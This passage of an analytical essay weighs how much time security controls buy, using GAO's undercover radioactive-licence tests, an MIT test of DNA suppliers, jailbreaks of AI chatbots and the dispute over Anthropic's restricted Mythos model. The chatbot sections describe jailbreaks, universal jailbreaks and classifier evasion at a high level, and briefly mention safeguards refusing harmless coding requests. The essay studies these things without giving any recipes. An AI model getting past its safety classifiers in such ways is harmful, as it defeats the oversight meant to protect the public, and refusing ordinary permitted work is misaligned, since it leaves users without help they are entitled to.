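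### What a delay is worth

CSS and Denuvo show why the length of a delay is a poor measure of its value. DVDs had been in American shops for about two and a half years when DeCSS appeared, much longer than Denuvo usually lasts. But few households owned a DVD player then, and the studios sold the great majority of their discs after CSS had failed. Denuvo protects each game separately, in the weeks when most people buy it, so it can protect most of a game's sales even if it fails after three months.

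A better measure is the share of the total harm that would have happened before the breach without the control. For a new game, nearly all of the harm would come in the first twelve weeks. The design of a printed gun is as dangerous in its tenth year as in its first, so a twelve-week delay is worth very little unless somebody uses the time to prepare.

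## Undercover tests of radioactive-material and DNA suppliers

Most people who staged the breaches described so far wanted to discredit or remove the control. Some government auditors and biologists have instead breached controls to get them tightened, and they designed their tests differently. They made a known number of attempts and posed as ordinary customers. The auditors also told the regulator before the public, and returned years later to check whether the fixes had worked.

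The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the licensing of radioactive materials. Hospitals, builders and oil companies use these materials in small sealed capsules, but someone could also scatter them with explosives in a "dirty bomb". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences in some states, and state agencies issue them in the rest.

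Regulators rank quantities of radioactive material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 quantity is one to ten times the amount that can permanently injure a person who handles it, and a category 2 quantity is ten to 1,000 times that amount.

### Two applications in 2007

GAO had warned in 2003 that terrorists might be able to get licences, and in late 2006 the NRC gave examiners new guidance on screening applicants. A Senate subcommittee asked GAO whether the changes were enough. *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. In February 2007, using only public information, they sent almost identical applications to the NRC and to one state agency.

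The NRC mailed the investigators a licence after about four weeks. Nobody had visited the company, which had no office. The investigators altered the licence to make it seem to allow unlimited purchases and showed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered a bulk discount. Together, the machines on offer contained a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. The investigators did not buy them, partly because they had nowhere safe to keep the material.

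The state examiner told the investigators that she would visit their premises before deciding, as her agency always did, and they withdrew the application. Because the two applications were so similar, the planned visit probably explains the different results.

GAO told the NRC about its undercover test on 1 June 2007, six weeks before testifying in public. Within two weeks, the NRC suspended licensing and issued stricter guidance. In a statement on the day of the testimony, the NRC promised to visit every new applicant or make them come in and prove they were genuine (NRC, 2007). It also said a dirty bomb made from these machines would give off about as much radiation as a CAT scan.

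An independent panel later concluded that GAO had succeeded because the NRC published its procedures, so the investigators knew every check in advance (Government Executive, *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials*, 2008). This makes the test more realistic, since a terrorist could have read the same procedures.

### The tests of 2015 and 2022

In 2008 the NRC told examiners to stop presuming that applicants were honest and to visit every applicant they did not know. GAO tested this reform with three new companies. The NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* dates the test to the first half of 2015. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that investigators rented an empty unit for each company and deliberately did nothing to make it look like a working business. A careful examiner should therefore have rejected all three applications.

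Two of the three regulators did not grant the investigators a licence. One asked for business documents that the investigators could not produce, and tried to verify a work history they had invented. The other wanted to see secure storage in place first. The third regulator's official accepted the company's promises and handed over a licence at the end of a visit. One supplier then agreed to sell based on the real licence, and another based on an altered copy. The two orders together would have given the investigators a category 2 quantity of radioactive material.

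The results were the opposite of what one would have expected from the NRC's reviews. The regulator that granted the licence had received satisfactory marks in every area of its latest review, while one of the regulators that refused had recently been under closer NRC oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

GAO told the NRC about the test in October 2015, nine months before publishing the results. The NRC provided extra training, set up two working groups and wrote to the 37 states that ran their own licensing. In 2019 it also revised its guidance on visits. But it still let sellers of category 3 quantities rely on a copy of the buyer's licence, while sellers of category 1 and 2 quantities had to confirm the licence with the regulator. NRC staff advised in 2017 against extending that requirement to category 3, because they thought the risk was too small to justify the cost.

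In its next test, in 2022, GAO used forged licences to order radioactive material directly from suppliers. Two suppliers issued invoices for category 3 quantities and accepted payment, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024). NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that GAO never took delivery, and that a third order failed because someone recognised the licence as fake.

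| Test | Licence applications | Licences granted | Purchases attempted | Purchases agreed | What the NRC did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 (1 withdrawn) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Required visits or interviews for new applicants |
| 2015 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Retrained examiners and revised its guidance |
| 2022 | none | none | 3 | 2 | Sent sellers reminders, then dropped a draft rule |

Chance alone could explain the difference between one licence in two attempts and one in three, so the totals are weak evidence about whether licensing improved. GAO also did not choose the three states in a way that would let it generalise. The NRC approved the 2007 application without a visit, whereas visits stopped two of the three companies in 2015. None of the three made any effort to look real, so the one approval is strong evidence that some examiners did not check carefully. For the same reason, the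 two refusals are only weak evidence that visits would stop a terrorist who furnished an office.

Suppliers accepted an altered or forged licence in five of six attempted purchases over 15 years. GAO had recommended in 2007 that the NRC find a way to prevent counterfeiting. The repeat tests therefore showed that the NRC had not fixed this problem, though it had partly fixed another. The suppliers who accepted the fakes were not necessarily careless, because the rules let them rely on a copy of the licence.

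In December 2021, the Commission had ordered work on a rule to close this gap, and after the 2022 test the NRC agreed that the problem needed timely action. Staff submitted a draft in December 2022. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two, with one seat empty, so the rule failed. In its June letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO complained that the NRC had still not added security features to ensure that buyers use only valid licences.

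### Orders to 38 DNA suppliers

The same method has exposed gaps in the sale of synthetic DNA. Biologists can order DNA online, and many suppliers screen the orders voluntarily. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* divides screening into checking whether the sequence could be dangerous and checking the customer's identity and scientific purpose.

According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006. This was a typical staged demonstration, with a single reported success. In October 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) approached 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, and it released the results in 2024.

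Esvelt, who led the group, told a Senate committee that 36 of the 38 suppliers had shipped DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Esvelt said the suppliers had done nothing illegal, because no law regulated DNA synthesis.

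The number of orders makes this much stronger evidence than the journalist's purchase. Suppose that only half of all suppliers would fill such an order. A single order would still succeed half the time. But if the group had picked its 38 suppliers at random, the chance that at least 36 would ship is

(703 + 38 + 1) ÷ 2^38 ≈ 1 in 370 million

where 703, 38 and 1 are the numbers of ways in which exactly two, one or none of the suppliers could refuse. Luck cannot explain the result, so the argument has been about what the suppliers knew.

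Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's trade group. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the IGSC called the study misleading. The group said that the suppliers knew the orders came from people linked to prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer.

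This objection is serious because if a supplier shipped because it recognised a respected university, its decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a stranger. The real buyers were MIT scientists with the FBI's approval, so on the IGSC's account the customer check reached a correct answer. Esvelt's description of a pseudonym and a false employer suggests otherwise, but both accounts could be true if the orders included the false details and suppliers also saw a link to MIT. The test would then show that an apparent connection to a good university is enough to get an order filled, which is a narrower finding but still worrying.

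Several IGSC companies gave the group a different explanation, according to its journal paper. They said they had noticed the controlled sequences and shipped them anyway because the sale was legal, and that they could not start demanding proof of authorisation without losing customers to less careful competitors. Only one of the 36 asked for such proof from a third party, because it had detected the toxin ricin in the order, not the influenza virus.

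The 36 therefore include both suppliers that noticed nothing and suppliers that noticed but shipped anyway. Better screening software might help the first group, but the second needs a rule that also binds its competitors. Esvelt told the Senate that the IGSC itself had asked Congress for regulation.

Testers could settle part of the dispute by sending the same order under several identities, some with a university connection and some without. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology organisation EBRC, describes a similar project, planned for 2024 and 2025, that would vary both the customers and the sequences. EBRC does not seem to have published the results.

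### Screening rules since the DNA test

When the MIT group published, the White House was already preparing a policy that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. The policy would have let suppliers vouch for their own screening. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revision. That July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the government in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to add outside audits and undercover tests of sequence and customer checks.

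Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025, *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* still described self-certification in the United States and voluntary guidance in Britain, with no agreed way to verify that a supplier's screening works. In 2026, scientists and technology executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, were still asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*. The MIT test gave them a striking number to cite but had not led to a legal requirement to screen.

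### What undercover buyers cannot measure

Telling the regulator first gives it time to fix a weakness before criminals hear about it. That worked well in 2007, when the NRC could change its procedures in days. In 2022 GAO waited about four months before publishing, and the weakness was still there more than four years later. Private disclosure helps only if the regulator is willing and able to act. Once GAO publishes, any weakness that hasn't been fixed is public knowledge.

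Even a realistic undercover buyer does not face an offender's legal risk. The NRC points out that GAO has legal authority to run these investigations, whereas anyone else who sought a licence under false pretences would be breaking the law. In the earlier model of violation, the expected penalty pF is therefore zero for the investigators. Their success rate measures how well the checks catch people who apply, but not how many people the penalties deter from applying.

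The tests also do not show how many real offenders attempt such purchases. GAO cites 4,356 incidents involving nuclear materials, including losses and thefts, that the NRC reported from 2013 through 2023, but this is not a count of fraudulent buyers.

The missing number matters to the dispute between GAO and the NRC. GAO put the cost of tracking category 3 materials and licences centrally at about $27 million over ten years, based on the NRC's own estimates. It cited studies by Sandia National Laboratories in which a single dirty bomb does $24 billion to $30 billion of damage, mostly through evacuation, clean-up and lost business. At the lower damage figure, tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such attack over the decade by

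$27 million ÷ $24 billion ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. GAO thinks the cost is obviously worth paying, while NRC staff judged the risk too low to justify it. Undercover purchases cannot tell them who is right, because the answer depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how many of those the tracking would stop.

The two agencies also count different harms. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and direct injuries from radiation, which a dirty bomb would probably not cause in large numbers. GAO points to a 2019 accident in Seattle in which contractors released a category 4 quantity of caesium at a University of Washington building. The building stayed shut for nearly two years, and the total cost was $156 million. The accident is strong evidence that releasing even a small quantity can be very expensive, although $156 million is far less than $24 billion.

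Better records would help estimate the number of attempts. An open letter published by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, calls for mandatory record-keeping by DNA suppliers as well as screening. Counting the suspicious orders that suppliers refused would give a minimum, though it would miss offenders who got through and people the checks deterred.

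## Published jailbreaks of AI chatbots

Within hours or days of a major model's release, someone posts screenshots of answers that the model should have refused to give and announces that its safeguards have failed. Unlike GAO's investigators, people who publish jailbreaks usually don't count their attempts or notify a regulator before going public.

The best-known of these jailbreakers is an anonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who has announced jailbreaks of most leading models and dismissed their guardrails as security theatre. 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, is more measured. It concludes from its catalogue of working jailbreaks that developers keep tightening their safeguards but never stop jailbreaks entirely.

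The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners. Fable 5 therefore came with extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. In the Claude apps, blocked requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

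Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It added that talking the model out of a refusal does not switch off the classifiers. The company had also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed them to produce genuinely dangerous material.

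Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and a review of usage can miss a jailbreak that the company's detectors fail to recognise. But readers of the post could not check Pliny's account either, because a screenshot does not show which model wrote the text, and few people can tell whether an answer about chemistry is correct.

### What the screenshots leave out

A genuine screenshot proves that a model once wrote something it should have refused. The answer may still be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance may not indicate risk. The better studies check for this. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) had three other AI models vote on every apparent success in hundreds of thousands of automated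 attempts. Both Claude models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall totals suggested.

Posts also rarely explain how broadly the method works. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI tests safeguards, distinguishes getting a chatbot to say something toxic once from finding a universal jailbreak, a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful help (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). Most posts don't report how many hours and failed attempts came first. When a post appears on launch day, nobody can yet know whether the method will still work after a patch or whether the company will close the account.

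In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as merely informational, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer that grades its own failures may be lenient, although the draft lets reviewers raise a calculated rating but not lower it. The scale also does not account for whether the company caught the user.

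### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Another jailbreak of Fable 5 had far larger consequences, and it apparently began as a research report rather than a public stunt. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, but it could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

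Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. A senior official blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration.

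Most jailbreak announcements lack this comparison. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. The company was testing its own product, but its account is specific enough for others to check. The company also says that government researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Users had complained about such refusals since the launch, when an IBM security researcher wrote that the model would not even read a blog post, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

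The Amazon report led to stricter controls for a while, as GAO's undercover tests had in 2007. Anthropic later relaxed one of them. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, from September any user could ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. This change came less than three months after the export order and permitted some of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

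### How long experts need

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Because it succeeded every time, how long it took to find each jailbreak is more informative than whether it found one.

| Model | Type of misuse | What AISI achieved | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness | 10 minutes |
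| Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | Universal jailbreak, which testers had to invent | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 2026 | Hacking | Universal jailbreak | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | Answers to single questions | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking | Some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion | About two more days |

The biological figures come from AISI's trends report and the GPT-5.5 figure from The Decoder. AISI supplied the interim results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and warned against using the timings to compare that model with others. The testing period was short, and the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks that the model carries out with software tools.

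The two biological tests are the best evidence of progress, because AISI reports them as a pair and the finished attacks worked about equally well. The effort required rose about fortyfold between them, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But AISI also found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks. More capable models were barely more robust, and capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The amount of work the developer had put into safeguards mattered most.

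AISI's testers also have unusual access. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes and internal policy guidance, showed them its monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off some protections and enforcement. An equally skilled outsider would presumably need longer to find a jailbreak.

AISI also jailbroke OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Its testers found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and OpenAI fixed the ones they reported, according to the security company Penligent.

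### Bounties and the price of a jailbreak

Bounty programmes also record failed attempts, so a success rate can be calculated. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break an earlier set of classifiers, designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

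The bounty for Fable 5's hacking safeguards had two parts. In one, members of the public attacked very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Anthropic does not report the number of participants. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two attempts each unlocked one of the simpler tasks. In the other part, a private group attacked Fable 5 itself and made 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

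Hours are a better measure of effort here than attempts, which averaged 36 seconds each. If successes occur at random, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true average of about one every 330 hours. That is roughly a week's work for eight people, which a criminal gang or an intelligence agency could manage but most individuals could not.

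The task was also harder than it would be for a real attacker, because participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back a step after the system blocked them. An automated attacker that Anthropic built for its own tests could go back, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5 percent of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent for Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Outside experts also did better than the crowd. A firm called Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards and used it to make Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but it found no universal jailbreak.

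These results fit what Anthropic had promised. It wrote that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be perfect. AISI succeeded with single questions within hours, which counts against that claim if the danger lies in single answers, but not if it lies in long hacking operations.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published calculations of how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for an AI model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its summary of the results, covers four models that its staff attacked with the same automated toolkit. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

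| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every field tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The prices are for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and does little more than run it. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's testers had broken GPT-5.6 before its launch, so a model that resists a cheap automated search can still fall to specialists. The prices do show that safeguards differ enormously in strength, so a jailbreak of one chatbot is poor evidence about another.

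### One success against many attempts

The sceptics point to AISI, where Davies puts his team's success rate at 100 percent, even though attacks have become much harder. Anthropic agrees that probably nobody can make a model immune to jailbreaks. A defender has to anticipate every method because a patient attacker needs only one that works. Publishing a working method leads to "break once, break everywhere", at least until the company patches the flaw.

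Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that safeguards are "speed bumps rather than barricades". Maor thinks they are unlikely to stop the attackers who matter most, the ones with time, money and motivation. If one chatbot refuses, an attacker can try another, so the strength of Fable 5's safeguards matters less if Grok 4.5 can do the same job. People can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

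OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would get an answer after about 12 tries on average instead of two or three, which is a small obstacle if the attacker can retry freely.

Trying again is not free on a hosted model, because the company can watch the attempts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that each failure leads the company to close the account with probability d. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

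s ÷ (s + (1 − s)d)

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the company never closes accounts, a patient attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If each failed attempt has just a 1 percent chance of getting the account closed, the attacker's chance of success with that account drops to about 9 percent. The attacker would then need about 11 accounts on average, each with a new identity and payment method. A state can arrange that easily, but an angry teenager probably cannot.

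These numbers are invented. The real value of d is the biggest gap in the public evidence. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looks for abuse afterwards, and Anthropic now keeps business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days as a safety measure. Neither company's account of these measures includes how often they catch a jailbreaker. AISI's and FAR.AI's results cannot supply this value because testers, like GAO's undercover buyers, do not face a real offender's risks.

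Chatbots also differ from a cracked DVD in that the company can repair a flaw for everyone at once, and a published jailbreak helps it do so. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on it with single hacking requests, and none worked. But a patch for one method may leave similar ones open, and AISI could not confirm how well OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 worked. Some of the jailbreaks that beat the weaker models in FAR.AI's tests used components from public forums, so evidently not every company makes the repairs it could.

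How much a patch achieves also depends on the kind of help an attacker wants. An attacker who wants a single set of instructions needs to succeed only once, and a later patch cannot take the answer back. An attacker who wants a model to carry out a long hacking operation needs the jailbreak to keep working through many steps, any of which may alert the company. Fable 5's safeguards did better against this second kind of attacker, at least in AISI's first few days of testing.

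AISI defends safeguards as a way to gain time. It expects each level of capability to become cheaper to build, which will make it harder to ensure that every capable model has strong safeguards. Until then, protecting the most capable and widely used models gives defenders a period, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", to fix vulnerable software and prepare in other ways. The length of this period depends partly on the least careful developer. In early June 2026 Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to twelve months.

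## Small models set against the restricted Claude Mythos

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards, it had tried a stricter control by letting only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said this model could find software vulnerabilities and build working attacks on them, called exploits, better than all but the most skilled people. Within two days, a security company called AISLE replied that cheap models, most of which anyone can download, could reproduce much of what Anthropic had shown. If so, attackers already had access to much of the capability that the restriction was meant to keep from them.

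Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first. It gave access to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free usage. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

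Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, as the system card notes that the company's own policy on dangerous models did not require it. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers were most worried about the model's ability to build complete attacks, followed by its ability to find flaws.

Anthropic promised only a delay, so proof that other models would eventually catch up would not undermine that promise. AISLE's claim was more damaging because it implied there was no delay for much of the work.

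### AISLE's test

AISLE runs an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities for its customers. It benefits if those customers believe they don't need Mythos, just as Anthropic benefits if they believe Mythos is unique. AISLE demonstrated a substitute for Mythos but never obtained the model itself, so it did not break the restriction. Its demonstration is closer to what officials said about the Clipper chip, that anyone who wanted to avoid the chip had simpler alternatives.

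Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, describes the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He took flaws that Anthropic had described in its announcement and extracted the piece of code containing each one. He gave the code to eight cheap models, often with hints about the context, and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered in a single reply, without using tools or running any code.

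The first case, Anthropic's main example, was a 17-year-old flaw in the free operating system FreeBSD. All eight models found it. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The second case was a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the related system OpenBSD. Only one of the eight models recovered the full reasoning. Another recovered most of it, and one labeled the code secure.

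Fort also told the models about the system's defences and asked how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. Their answers were mostly sensible, but none included the step that had made Mythos's attack work. Several suggested other methods, which AISLE did not test.

These results are evidence about one part of the job. A search through a large program starts with hundreds of thousands of files, and the searcher has to decide which ones deserve a close look. AISLE could skip that stage because Anthropic had already published the answer. Fort acknowledged this, writing that his tests did not show that open models could "autonomously discover and weaponize this vulnerability end-to-end". He called the scores an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search.

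He replied that a good system narrows the search before it uses a model, and that Anthropic's own procedure does so too. It ranks files by how promising they look and runs many copies of Mythos on them. This is a fair point, because Anthropic had credited the model with results that were partly due to the software around it. But his test did not measure how well the cheap models would do inside such a system.

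Readers could easily miss these limits. A month later, Bruce Schneier, whose book Karn had once wanted to export on a disk, linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model. He said the model needed more help from the user but was "just as good" (Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

### The same code after the repair

A reader named Chase Brower found a bigger problem when he gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and repeated it with six models, showing each one the flawed code three times and the repaired code three times. The table also includes AISLE's grades for the same models on the OpenBSD case.

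| Model | Right on flawed code | Right on repaired code | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 | |

The models scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed code, but they also flagged repaired code as vulnerable 67 percent of the time. A flag was only 1.5 times as likely on flawed code as on repaired code, so it was weak evidence of a vulnerability. This is somewhat better than a program that labels all code vulnerable, which would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed code.

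An invented example shows what this would mean in a real search. Suppose that one function in 1,000 is flawed (a function is a small, self-contained piece of a program). The models catch the flawed one, and they also raise false alarms on two-thirds of the other 999:

999 × 12/18 = 666

Someone would have to check about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. At an hour each, confirming one flaw would take roughly four months of full-time work.

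The true figure could be much lower. Repaired code looks almost the same as flawed code, which makes it an unusually hard test, and ordinary code would probably produce fewer false alarms. Fort also thought the wording of his prompts had encouraged the models to look for problems. A buyer would also choose the best model, which made no mistakes in its three runs here, but at 95 percent confidence that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63 percent. The same model had failed another of AISLE's tests by calling a short, harmless program critically vulnerable.

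The calculation weakens one of Fort's main arguments. He proposed that defenders scan everything with cheap models, because he thought a thousand adequate detectives who look everywhere will beat one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Cheap models make the search cheaper, but they don't reduce the cost of checking the findings, which at these error rates would be far higher than the cost of the search.

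Fort answered that the rest of the system has to filter the alarms. Sixteen further checks, each as good as the first, would reduce the 666 false alarms to about one only if they made their mistakes independently. They would not, because the most common false alarm rested on the same misreading of the code. Building an attack and seeing whether it works is a more reliable filter, and Mythos was furthest ahead at this.

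### Finding flaws and building attacks

The evidence on attacks is fairly strong. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on a simulated company break-in with 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had ever completed them all. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

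Two academic benchmarks tested whether models could turn already repaired flaws into working attacks. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws on the first benchmark. No other model did so for any flaw with the same setup, though one did for two flaws when using private software. On the second benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's best model. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the first benchmark's creators checked the results.

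In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can build attacks. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI could not tell how large an advance Mythos Preview was in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million in usage, and an older model with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mozilla's results allow a closer comparison between models. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser with Mythos Preview,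 over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, although it may also have searched harder the second time.

Epoch AI did find signs that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by attacking it. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. An update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, independent firms and a few Anthropic staff had checked 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model rated as serious. Of these, 90.6 percent were genuine, or about one false alarm for every ten real finds. This cannot fairly be compared with AISLE's 666, because Anthropic's figure describes reports that a complete system had already filtered, while AISLE's describes raw answers.

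AISLE's own working record makes a better case. Fort set it out in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, after the US government's export order in June. The company had used widely available models to find more than 200 officially catalogued vulnerabilities, including 20 of the 23 disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, from September 2025 to April 2026. In the April release, AISLE received credit for finding five flaws and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE also found three new flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching it.

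These were real searches of heavily checked software, and its maintainers confirmed the results, so they are far better evidence than eight models reading a chosen extract. They show that a specialist team could find serious flaws without Mythos, and much of the work predates its announcement. They are weaker evidence about the small models in the April test, because AISLE adapts some of its models and surrounds them with its own software. Fort does not report how many false alarms the system produced or what the searches cost, and he chose which projects to compare.

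The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing". Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, but only one was real, and it was minor. Public AI tools, including AISLE's, had already checked curl, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

Fort does not claim to match Mythos at writing attacks. He argues that defenders don't need to, because attackers can't use a flaw once it has been repaired. That is sensible advice for defenders, but it doesn't address Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model, which was to keep attackers from using it to build attacks.

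A team as capable as AISLE's could find flaws with public models in April 2026, and presumably so could a good intelligence service. The restriction did little to stop either from looking. It could do more against criminals who lack both the expertise to narrow a search and the skill to turn a flaw into an attack. AISLE could not test this because its experts narrowed the search themselves.

### How much time the restriction bought

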